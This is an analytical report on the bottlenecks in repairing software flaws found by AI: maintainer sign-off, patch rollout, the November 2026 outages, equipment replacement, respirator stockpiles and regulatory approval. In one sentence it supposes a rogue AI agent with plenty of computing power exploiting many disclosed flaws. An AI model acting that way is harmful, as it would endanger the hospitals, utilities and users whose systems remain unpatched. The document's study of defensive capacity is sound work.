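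A project could automatically approve an AI-written fix if it changes only a few lines, leaves the program's interfaces unchanged, passes every test and is accepted by several different AI reviewers. A person would handle everything else. If fixes for six in ten of the open flaws on the dashboard qualified, 1,783 flaws would remain, and maintainers would clear them in about a year and a half at their current pace. The project would need to exclude security-critical code from automatic approval and have a quick way to undo a bad change.

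### Which parts of sign-off are a choice

Most of the waiting comes from decisions that people could make differently. Anthropic could hire more than six firms to review its candidates. This alone would lengthen the maintainers' queue, so Anthropic should also send a tested patch with each report. Stenberg says the reports curl gets rarely contain a fix. AI companies and the businesses that use open-source software for free could pay for maintainers. Each project decides whether every small fix needs a person's approval and how many maintainers must agree.

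Other parts of human review can't be removed by changing a rule. Somebody has to know what the software is for and which of its odd behaviours other programs depend on. Even an expert needs hours to days to understand a difficult report. AI models also get some patches wrong, and a project that stops checking them will miss those errors without making them less frequent.

If everything within people's control goes well, sign-off for an ordinary flaw might therefore take a few days. The wolfSSL maintainers signed off in less than a day in the case described earlier. A buildout that starts with untrained or overworked reviewers will be much slower, because hiring and training take months, but projects can recruit reviewers before stronger models produce the next wave of reports.

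## Installing fixes on running systems

After a maintainer releases a patch, somebody has to install it on every machine that runs the software. Phones and browsers mostly update themselves. Hospitals, banks and air traffic control often take weeks or months to install a patch, partly because a bad update can stop their systems from working. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes.

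### From a published patch to a protected machine

An organisation first has to find out which of its systems contain the flaw. This is easy for a program its staff installed, but hard for a library inside another company's product. Developers had built Log4j into a huge number of other Java programs, so administrators couldn't find it by checking a list of installed software. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours, or about 16 years of work for one person, responding to the Log4j flaw.

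Staff then install the patch on a test system and check that the programs they depend on still work. If the patch requires a restart, they wait for a maintenance window, a period when the system can be out of use. A hospital can't restart its medication system during a ward round, and air traffic control operates around the clock. With one window a month, a patch that is ready on a random day waits about 15 days on average.

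Careful organisations install the patch on a few machines first, watch them, and then extend it to the rest in stages. They also keep a way to go back to the old version. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without releasing it in stages, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

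Browser makers can install fixes more easily than hospitals can. They control both the program and the way it updates, and they have millions of similar copies in use. They can send a new version to a small share of users, check the crash reports, and stop if something is wrong. A crash usually delays a user by a minute or two. A hospital may have the only system in the world with its particular mix of equipment and software, so nobody else can discover its problems first.

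### How long installation takes

Verizon, the telecoms company, measures patching in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report. The 2024 edition looked at flaws that attackers were already using, which organisations had the most reason to repair:

| Time since the patch became available | Share of flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 85% |
| 60 days | 47% |
| 180 days | 20% |
| One year | 8% |

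Organisations needed about 55 days to repair half of these flaws. The 2025 edition covered devices that connect a company's network to the internet, such as firewalls. Owners fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in these devices during the year, and the median repair took 32 days. Both editions predate the surge in patches in 2026, so they don't show whether owners have since sped up or fallen further behind.

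Fixing the last few percent of systems can take many years. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Two years after the flaw was disclosed, the security company Veracode found that 2.8% of the applications it scanned still used a version that contained it. About a third used a much older version that its developers had stopped supporting in 2015.

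### Why a patch starts a race

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a patched program, and the changes often show where the flaw was. Attackers can still use that flaw on any machine without the patch. Publishing a patch therefore protects people who install it quickly but can increase the danger for everyone else.

Google's security company Mandiant measured when attackers started using a flaw, relative to the release of its patch. For the flaws it studied, the average fell from 63 days after release in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. If defenders patch at the pace Verizon measured, more than 85% of such flaws are still open on the fifth day.

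AI can further shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. Maintainers often keep a flaw secret until suppliers have prepared their updates, but small public clues can reveal it. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, which makes the secrecy less useful, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He wants projects to produce and release patches faster.

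Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw in a project's main code but not in the version people download. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searches for these cases and estimates that there are thousands, including serious ones in popular projects (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). Users who install every update promptly are still exposed, and attackers can study the repair in the project's public code history.

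Nisimi attributes missing fixes in old versions more to neglected release work than to ignorance. In most cases the maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw, and the record of the change often cited an official warning about it. But only they know which old versions they still support, and they usually have to copy a fix into each one by hand. Some projects have a label that should trigger the copying automatically, but nobody uses it, or the automation doesn't work. Nisimi's scans suggest that missing fixes are now easy to find, so maintainers could run the same search before every release.

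### The flood of patches in 2026

Microsoft released its 622 July fixes on a single day, a record at the time. In the first 18 days of November it fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security company Qualys in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Microsoft combines many fixes into one update, which saves customers from installing each one separately. But if one fix breaks a hospital's scanning software, the hospital may have to hold back all the others in the same update.

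Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Few hospitals or water companies could hire on that scale, even though they may run the same software.

Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, now releases kernel updates every two weeks. Once a fix is ready, it waits about a week on average for the next release. If a customer installs updates once a month, the fix then waits about another two weeks on average, so even more frequent releases would save that customer only a few days.

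Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this "buys the time needed to fix the vulnerability properly". Such workarounds can protect a system through most of the wait if its owner applies them.

Owners can also install the most urgent patches first. By mid-November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on 1,363 of the 100,000 or so flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed. It also depends on how much effort today's attackers are willing to make, and a rogue agent with plenty of computing power could try to exploit far more flaws. Nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

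### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of large computer failures led many Americans to suspect a cyberattack. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine of them, with the explanations available by 18 November. None of the reporting pointed to an attack.

| Date | Organisation | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Defect in an update from July, exposed by heavy load |
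| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New router flooded the network |
| 13 November | Workday, which runs payroll software | Services at a backup site wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | No details |
| 16 November | United Airlines | No details |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Patch for flaws in the programming language PHP |
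| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | No details |

Microsoft's failure is the best documented. In July, the company installed a fix on the gateway servers that connect users to its email service. The fix contained a defect that could exhaust a server's processor and memory under heavy load. It passed Microsoft's load tests, but these mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem was worse on machines with more cores. Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026) adds that the simulated traffic in the company's labs differed from real traffic.

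The defect did no noticeable harm for four months. Then, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the company's Teams service had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. When some servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which failed in turn. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

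Restarting the servers didn't help, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Microsoft couldn't simply go back to the old version, because the change was months old. Its engineers spent about 15 hours developing and installing an update that restored the earlier behaviour of that part of the code, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

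The FAA's trouble began with a new router that a contractor, L3Harris, had just installed in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of replacing old copper lines with fibre optic ones. Funk and Freking (2026), in *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop*, report that 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed 25-year-old routers across the network. Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres, and the FAA stopped all departures nationwide for more than four hours.

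Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights between that Friday and Sunday, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). The FAA paused the installations and switched off the 68 other new routers already in place, according to Moon's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop* (2026). The agency could do this because the old routers still worked. L3Harris later traced the flood of messages to incompatible routers, according to Associated Press' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026).

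A classified internal network at the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, was disrupted for three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after staff patched flaws in PHP. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency had mostly returned to normal by 20 November. A source quoted in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) said that the network had been unstable for weeks, so the patch may not have been the only problem.

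### Did rushed patching cause the outages?

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, thought the evidence so far pointed toward "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". He said AI-discovered flaws had led organisations to change their systems faster than those systems could handle. Hochstein also mentions reports that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress something similar. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said patches sometimes cause short-term disruption, but there was no evidence the outages were connected.

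Security experts described how rushed fixes could cause outages. Yuval Itzchakov, a founder of a company that sells automated security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing, and can change components that everything else depends on. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that the detection of flaws has improved dramatically, but correcting them has not sped up equally. Vasant Dhar, another professor there, complained that nobody had fully explained anything, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

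The explanation fits the NSA case well, although Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reports that it was unknown whether AI had found the flaws. In the other cases, it fits less well or too little has been published to judge. Microsoft's outage came from a faulty fix, but the fix was four months old and had passed tests, and Microsoft's account doesn't describe it as an urgent security patch. The FAA was modernising its network, and Workday's trouble came from its backup arrangements.

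Downdetector, a website where people report services that aren't working, received 6.4 million US reports in the seven days to 17 November, four times the usual number. Yet Mark Giles, research director at its parent company, told Fortune that the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) gives the figures behind this view. Downdetector counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. It records slightly more than one large outage a week on average, and recorded four that week. Excluding the pandemic years, outages in its US and UK data have fallen since about 2022.

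A simple calculation supports Giles. If large outages occurred independently at an average of 1.2 a week, about two weeks a year would have four or more by chance alone. October also counts against the patching theory. Researchers disclosed so many serious flaws that security specialists called the month "Black October", and organisations rushed to fix them, but Downdetector recorded few outages.

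Downdetector's data doesn't show what causes an outage, and it wouldn't include one on a classified network. Faulty patches can also cause damage much later, as Microsoft's did. Most likely, one outage came from urgent security patching, several came from other changes to complex systems, and their timing was largely accidental. More patches still mean more changes, so the risk Warner described is real even if it explains little of that week's outages.

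### How much of the wait AI can remove

AI can help most with finding affected systems. Agents can search code, machines and suppliers' documents for a vulnerable library much faster than people can, if the owner gives them access. They can also write tests, and replay recorded traffic against a patched copy of a system. An imaginary hospital might save this much time:

| Step | Without AI | With AI | With AI and weekly windows |
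|---|---|---|---|
| Finding affected systems | 5 days | 0.5 days | 0.5 days |
| Testing | 10 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Waiting for a maintenance window | 15 days | 15 days | 3.5 days |
| Installing in stages and watching | 10 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Total | 40 days | 24.5 days | 13 days |

AI makes the first two steps six times as fast, but the whole process only 1.6 times as fast. Weekly maintenance windows then save almost as much time as AI did. The hospital might have to accept more interruptions or add a second server, so that staff can update one while the other keeps working.

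During a staged rollout, AI can read the logs of every machine and stop the update at the first sign of trouble. A larger first stage is more likely to reveal a rare fault. If a fault affects one machine in a thousand, a first stage of 100 machines has a 10% chance of revealing it, while one of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

More machines don't help with faults that depend on rare conditions. If the conditions that expose a defect occur about once in four months, as they did for Microsoft's defect, a week of watching has only about a 6% chance of revealing it. Better simulations could create some of these conditions, but engineers have to think of them first, and Microsoft's tests missed a problem that depended on something as ordinary as the number of processor cores.

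AI could also prepare and rehearse a way to undo each update. Undoing an update works best soon after installation, before other changes depend on the new version. Undoing a security patch reopens the flaw, so the owner needs another safeguard until a better patch is ready.

None of this helps if owners don't act. Some don't know they have the software, some have nobody to maintain it, and some own equipment that can't be updated. Suppliers can reduce the problem by making updates automatic or by running the software themselves, so that one installation protects every customer. But one mistake then affects every customer. Microsoft's outage disrupted email in more than 70 countries.

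Everyone else still has to decide how much testing to skip. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping a hospital's systems for a day, and a break-in would stop them for ten days. Testing first is then worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during the delay is below 0.2%. The chance was probably lower than that for most flaws disclosed in 2026, so the hospital could test first. If AI lets attackers use most flaws within days of a patch, the hospital will have to rush many more updates and accept more outages.

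## Buying and replacing physical equipment

Some devices can't be patched, because the manufacturer has stopped writing patches or the device can't accept them. Their owners have to replace them or find another way to keep attackers out. Replacement often takes years. AI can speed up the planning and paperwork, but most of that time is spent finding the money, waiting for factories and getting trained people to the site. Demand from AI data centres has also begun to delay some of the equipment.

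### Equipment that outlives its software

Many industrial controllers use Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that doesn't let a controller check who sent a command. Anyone who can reach such a controller over the network can make it open a valve. A newer version of the protocol adds this check, but an old controller may lack the memory or processing power to run it. The FBI warned in 2022 of a similar problem in hospitals, where medical devices often stay in use for 10 to 30 years but manufacturers may support their software for a much shorter time.

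Because equipment lasts so long, owners replace only a small part of it each year. The table shows how much they would replace in 18 months at the normal pace, and how much factories would have to raise output to replace all of it in that time.

| Equipment | Typical service life | Replaced in 18 months | Output needed to replace all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 3–5 years | 30–50% | 2–3 times normal |
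| Industrial controllers | 10–15 years | 10–15% | 7–10 times normal |
| Medical devices | 10–30 years | 5–15% | 7–20 times normal |
| Large power transformers | 40 years | 4% | 27 times normal |

The lifetimes for office and industrial equipment come from a guide by NIST, the US standards agency. The figure for transformers is probably too low, since the average large transformer in the US was already nearly 40 years old in 2014, according to the Department of Energy. Many newer devices can take updates, so owners don't have to replace everything. But if a fifth of industrial controllers needed early replacement within 18 months, the factories that make them would still have to double or triple their output.

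Military hardware takes even longer. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes that work on the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Planners have been able to assume that science would move slowly enough for such equipment to stay useful, but Generous, Cook and Pruet expect AI to make that assumption wrong. Buyers can reduce the problem by requiring spare memory and a secure way to install new software, so that equipment can sometimes be updated instead of replaced.

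### From a budget to a working machine

A water company that wants new controllers first has to find out what it owns and write down what the replacements must do. It then needs a budget. Public bodies usually set theirs once a year, so a request that just misses the deadline can wait almost twelve months. The company then puts the contract out to tender and compares the suppliers' bids. The winner builds and delivers the controllers. Installers fit them while part of the plant is shut down, and engineers test them before anyone relies on them.

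Procurement law sets a minimum length for some of these waits. Under the European Union's standard open procedure, suppliers normally get at least 30 days to bid electronically, or 15 in urgent cases. The buyer must then usually wait ten days before signing, so that losing bidders can object. The European Court of Auditors found that the average procedure took 96 days in 2021, up from 63 in 2011. In the US, a losing bidder can complain to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the contract is usually on hold until it does.

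These rules make favouritism and waste harder. EU law lets a buyer skip the public tender in cases of extreme urgency, but only if the buyer couldn't have foreseen the event that caused it. A government that has warned about AI-enabled attacks for years may struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen one. Legislators could write a separate exception for the buildout in advance.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from US networks

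The US programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE is a well-documented case of replacement for security reasons. US officials consider the equipment a threat to national security. In August 2018, Congress limited the use of federal money for it. A March 2020 law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, to reimburse carriers, most of them small and rural, for removing, replacing and disposing of it.

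Donovan (2024), in *Communications Networks Safety and Security*, reports that Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020 and the FCC opened applications in October 2021. The 96 applicants asked for a total of $5.6 billion. This was more than earlier estimates because those had left out some costs, Congress had made more companies eligible, and prices had risen. In July 2022 the FCC approved $4.98 billion in costs, $3.08 billion more than it had, so it promised each carrier only 39.5% of its approved costs.

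The approvals covered 126 projects by 85 recipients, according to the FCC. Each recipient had a year from its first payment to finish, and the programme was originally due to end in July 2024. By the start of that year, about 10% of recipients had finished. The FCC had granted 139 extensions by late 2024, 118 of them at least partly because of the funding shortfall.

Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024. Payments from the new money began on 8 May 2025, and carriers then had another year to finish, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Priority 1 Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026). Many needed still more time. By June 2026, carriers had certified 53 of the 126 projects as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

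Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that only 13 projects were done as of the previous December's report. Full funding and a firm deadline probably explain much of the increase. Some of it may be paperwork, because carriers that had certified their work before the extra money arrived had to certify it again.

In May 2026, the FCC gave 26 companies more time under its rip-and-replace programme (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026), and in June it extended the deadlines of another four (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026). Most of the unfinished projects then had a deadline of 8 November 2026. In September, the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) extended four carriers' deadlines again, one of them to March 2027. Level 3, a larger company that joined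 the programme late, has until May 2027.

The ban also made the old equipment less safe while it remained in use. Carriers are not allowed to buy new equipment or services from the banned suppliers, so they can't properly patch what they have or ask the manufacturer for help with a fault. Donovan, who heads an association of small carriers, made this point while asking Congress for money, but it follows directly from the ban. A government that orders a replacement should plan how to protect the old equipment until it is replaced.

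However, the number of finished projects understates the gain in security, because several carriers had already removed all their Huawei and ZTE equipment and were only waiting to complete the new network.

### How much of the delay was money, supply or labour

From the law of March 2020 to the deadline of November 2026 is 80 months:

| Period | Months | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| March–December 2020 | 9.5 | Congress had not provided any money |
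| December 2020–October 2021 | 10 | The FCC was setting up the programme |
| October 2021–July 2022 | 8.5 | Carriers applied and the FCC reviewed the applications |
| July 2022–May 2025 | 34 | Carriers had only 39.5% of the money |
| May 2025–May 2026 | 12 | Carriers had full funding and a year to finish |
| May–November 2026 | 6 | Supplies, workers, weather and permits caused delays |

Lack of money accounts for up to 43.5 months, more than half the total. This is an upper limit because carriers did some of the work with partial funding during those months and were often short of equipment as well. Setting up the programme and reviewing applications took another 18.5 months, which leaves 18 months of fully funded work.

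The carriers' own reports show how the obstacles changed:

| Obstacle | January 2024 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 47% | – | – |
| Supply | 41% | 17% | 35% |
| Labour | 14% | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 10% | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and site access | – | – | 11% |
| Slow review of claims | 26% | – | – |

Once Congress had supplied the money, equipment became the most common obstacle. Dividing the last six months in proportion to the June 2026 complaints gives a crude estimate of nearly three months for supply, just over one each for labour and weather, and just under one for permits. Carriers can get an extension only if the delay was not their fault, so they have good reason to blame suppliers and storms. The FCC does ask for evidence, and it rejected two requests in March 2026 for lack of detail.

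A few missing parts often hold up the rest of the work. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Advantage Cellular ordered its equipment in November 2025 for delivery in February. The supplier kept postponing the last three pieces, finally to 18 May. Advantage needed only a few days to install them. Another carrier, Viaero, said that a crew can't start on a site until every part has arrived, so one late delivery can disrupt the schedule at several sites. Viaero also struggled to find crews qualified to climb towers, partly because larger carriers wanted them at the same time.

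Some delays depend on where the equipment is. Union Telephone has 115 sites on government or tribal land, where a permit typically takes 15 months and has taken as long as 51. Some permits allow work for three months of the year or less. One Alaskan carrier has to book space on barges that run from May to September. Another carrier couldn't work on a tower until autumn because migratory birds were nesting on it.

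### Transformers and memory chips

Large power transformers change the voltage of electricity on the high-voltage grid. Defenders want spares because an attacker who controls a grid's switches may be able to damage the machines connected to it. In a 2007 test, engineers at a US government laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers.

A large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them for a specific site. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, compared with about 50 weeks in 2021. The wait was 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. A utility that ordered a transformer with the average wait in mid-2025 would receive it in late 2027.

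If AI eliminated six weeks of design work, the wait would fall only from 128 weeks to 122. Standard designs would help more, because utilities could share spares and factories could build equipment before receiving orders. In 2024, a US government advisory council on infrastructure proposed that the government act as the buyer of last resort for a shared reserve, which would also make it less risky for manufacturers to expand.

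Memory chips have become scarce largely because of AI. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and fixed orders for AI take up about half of the available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026.

The shortage has reached the Huawei and ZTE programme too. WorldCell told the FCC that it couldn't get servers and network switches with current memory chips, and that other work had to wait for them. Advantage's supplier blamed memory shortages for part of its delay. Data centres also compete for other equipment. Viaero waited for units that distribute electrical power, and NfinityLink may have to wait up to 12 months for core network equipment. (NfinityLink also lost six weeks to a ransomware attack while it was replacing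 its insecure equipment.)

AI helps defenders search their software for flaws, but the operators of the data centres it runs in are buying up the memory chips defenders need for new hardware. New memory factories will eventually help, but they take years to build. Micron, an American manufacturer, started work on one in Idaho in 2023 and said in late 2025 that it expected the first output in mid-2027.

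Governments could act sooner by requiring suppliers to fill critical orders first, as the US did with protective masks in 2020. Giving priority to a rural carrier that needs a few servers would hardly affect the supply of servers for AI. Doing so for every hospital and utility would affect it more, and officials would have to stop companies from calling ordinary purchases urgent.

### Masks for a pandemic

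Against an airborne disease, people need respirators, masks that seal against the face and filter the air. Carias and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Demand for Respirators and Surgical Masks During a Hypothetical Influenza Pandemic in the United States*, estimated that the country would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion of them in their main scenario and up to 7.3 billion in the most demanding one. The manufacturer 3M raised its US output from 22 million a month to 95 million during 2020, which allows a rough comparison:

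| Disposable respirators | Cost at $1 each | Time at 3M's higher US output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | $1.7 billion | 18 months |
| 3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | 37 months |
| 7.3 billion | $7.3 billion | 77 months |

Other manufacturers and imports would shorten these times, although several countries restricted exports of masks in 2020. New factories need machines to make the fine filter fabric. NPR reported in March 2020 that such a machine took at least five or six months to make and assemble. AI could help plan a factory, but the machines would still have to come from a few specialised suppliers.

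Disposable respirators also expire, typically after about five years. To keep 3.5 billion in date, the government would have to buy 700 million a year. Hospitals could use some of the older ones, but in a normal year they need far fewer than 700 million.

Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters would be cheaper than disposable ones in a long emergency. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, counted about 55 million essential workers in 2020. Equipping each of them at an assumed $30, including spare filters, would cost $1.65 billion. Giving each of them a new disposable respirator every shift for 125 shifts would take almost 6.9 billion respirators and cost $6.9 billion. Each worker should also have a fit test, because a mask that leaks protects poorly. At 20 minutes per worker, the tests would take 18 million hours, or a year's work for about 9,000 people. The government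 could start testing before the threat appears, though some people will later need a different size.

Money for such a stockpile is easier to find during an emergency than before one. The US national stockpile handed out most of its respirators in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them when Covid arrived. Generous and colleagues describe a deep reluctance to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never appear. Even a successful stockpile may sit in a warehouse for decades and look like a waste of money, though a few billion dollars is little compared with the cost of a pandemic.

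### What AI could speed up

AI agents could do much of the preparation, such as listing an owner's equipment from purchase records and network data, drafting the requirements and comparing bids. They could also catch expensive purchasing mistakes. Pine Telephone began installing a router in January 2026 and found that the model its supplier had chosen didn't work with its network. The replacement was due at the end of May, with another ten weeks of adjustments to follow. Checking the technical documents before ordering might have prevented the delay.

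The gain for the Huawei and ZTE programme as a whole would have been smaller. If AI had cut the 18.5 months of set-up and review to three, the programme would have taken about 64 months instead of 80. Full funding from the start could have saved up to 34 months. Congress would probably not have provided the money much sooner with better forecasts, since it learned of the shortfall in February 2022 and took until December 2024 to cover it.

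By 2026, faster claims review could also save little time. The FCC had received more than 57,000 claims by May and took about two weeks on average to review each one. Instant review would help carriers short of cash, but it wouldn't make their antennas arrive earlier.

Late software sometimes delays new equipment. Gogo, which provides internet access on aircraft, couldn't switch to its new network because a supplier's software was many months overdue. AI might have finished that software sooner, but Gogo would still have needed flight tests and approval from aviation regulators. AI could also redesign equipment to avoid scarce parts. A router that works with an older, more plentiful type of memory would be useful in 2026 if the manufacturer could test it and start production before the memory shortage eased.

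AI may be most useful here for choosing what to replace first. Suppose a utility has 1,000 obsolete controllers, 80 of which could let an attacker endanger people, and can replace 100 a year. If it started with those 80, it could replace them all within ten months. If it replaced controllers in random order, it would reach only about seven of the 80 in that time. Ranking the controllers depends on knowing what each one does, so experienced operators should check the AI's ranking.

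### Robots and automated factories

The estimates so far assume that people still do the physical work, but Ajeya Cotra expects this to change. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in the early 2030s AI will probably surpass the best experts at everything people can do remotely on a computer. Perhaps a year or two later, AI systems could control enough machines to run chip factories, repair them and gather the raw materials. At first they would rely on human workers to build the robots. Cotra notes that larger models and more data are improving robotics, just as they improve other AI.

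People who expect a rapid industrial expansion point to the history of economic growth. By Cotra's rough figures, the most advanced economies now grow by about 2% a year, compared with perhaps 0.1% in 3000 BC. More people produced more ideas, which allowed farmers to feed more people. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more of themselves, they could restart this loop and run it much faster. Supporters accept that particular bottlenecks would slow growth, but they don't see why any of them would hold it to 2% or even 10%.

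Sceptics point out that electricity, television and computers transformed daily life over the past 150 years without lifting growth above its usual 2%, though people predicted a great acceleration each time. A story in which robots build factories that build more robots can sound convincing because it leaves out the broken parts, missing permits and late deliveries that nobody foresaw. Cotra, who leans towards expecting faster growth, says each side has a ready explanation for why the other is wrong, which may be why their views have not converged.

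The speed of a defensive buildout depends heavily on how quickly automated production could double. Automated factories that began with 1% of today's output of a product would need nearly seven doublings to match it. That would take about seven months if output doubled every month, but almost seven years if it doubled every year. The first doublings would probably be slow, because building the robots requires motors, memory chips and electrical equipment. Defenders with a head start of a year or two should therefore plan mainly around existing factories.

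AI may help with the shortage of workers before robots do. It could guide a less experienced technician through a job by video and check each connection. But one tower owner in northern Wisconsin admits only crews it has certified. When the crew Country Wireless had booked withdrew, the carrier had to wait until September 2026 for another. Faster training would have helped only if the owner had also certified people faster.

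### Keeping attackers away from old equipment

A compensating control can often protect a device years before its replacement arrives. The owner usually pays for the protection by giving up some of what the device can do:

| Control | What it prevents | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| A firewall that admits only approved messages | Contact from unapproved machines | Easy changes, because every new connection needs approval |
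| A link that carries data only outwards | Commands from outside | Remote control, so staff must travel to the site |
| Disconnection from every network | Attacks over the network | Remote monitoring, automatic records and online updates |
| Removal without replacement | Any attack through the device | The service it provided |

In January 2025, US authorities warned that patient monitors from the Chinese manufacturer Contec contained a backdoor. No patch existed at the time. The Food and Drug Administration advised users to unplug the network cable, turn off wireless connections and read the screen at the bedside. Anyone who relied on remote monitoring had to stop using the device. Suppose one nurse had been watching 20 of these monitors from a desk. Checking each screen in person every 15 minutes, at one minute per check, would take 80 minutes of nursing time every hour. A hospital could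 do this for a few days, but might not have enough staff to continue until new monitors arrived.

Removing equipment can do even more harm. Before Congress supplied the missing money, one carrier in the Rocky Mountains was deciding which parts of its network to shut down. Donovan told senators that the carrier would have to stop serving more than 70,000 of its 122,000 square miles, and that only 91 of 456 healthcare facilities would keep coverage. The network had 13 to 14 million visitors a year using it, and it was often the only one available to them, including for emergency calls. Donovan chose these figures to persuade Congress, but removing the equipment without replacing it would clearly have left some people unable to call for help.

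Firewall rules usually cost the least, and AI can make them much quicker to write. An agent could study a record of a controller's network traffic, list the machines the controller needs to communicate with, and write rules that block the rest. The main danger is blocking rare but important traffic. If a controller contacts its backup server once every three months, a one-month record has about a one-in-three chance of including that contact. Engineers should review the list, and the firewall should at first report unexpected messages without blocking them.

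None of these controls is perfect. Firewalls have flaws, and owners often take weeks to patch them. Disconnected equipment can still be infected by devices people carry in. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, and probably got in on USB sticks.

Even so, the utility with 1,000 obsolete controllers might put firewalls in front of most of them within months, while replacing them all would take ten years. It could then start by replacing the controllers that are still dangerous behind a firewall and those that staff can't use properly without an outside connection.

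## Regulatory approval and safety certification

Hospitals, airlines and government agencies often can't use a new or repaired product until an official body has approved it. AI can draft the application in hours and help officials read it. But approval also requires evidence that the product works and is safe. Gathering that evidence takes months for a vaccine, and AI has so far done little to shorten this step.

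### What approval buys

Patients can't tell by looking whether a vaccine will protect them, and the company that makes it has an incentive to be optimistic. Approval means someone independent has checked the evidence and how the company makes the product. In April 1955, US officials licensed a polio vaccine within hours of hearing that it had worked in a large trial. The design was sound, but one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had failed to kill the virus in some batches. Those batches paralysed more than 150 people and killed ten.

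The wait for approval has four parts, which need different remedies:

| Part of the wait | What sets its length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | How fast staff analyse data and write | AI |
| Waiting in a queue | The number of applications per reviewer | More reviewers or lighter checks |
| Official review | Reading, questions and answers | AI, and seeing data before a trial ends |
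| Gathering evidence | How fast bodies respond and people fall ill | Accepting a different kind of evidence |

### Moderna's 342 days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a good example because most of its dates are public. Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Within two days, scientists at Moderna and the NIH, the US medical research agency, had settled the vaccine's genetic sequence, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Moderna has published the dates of the first batch, and later dates come from regulators' records.

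| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Genome becomes public | – |
| 13 January | Scientists finish the design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 25 |
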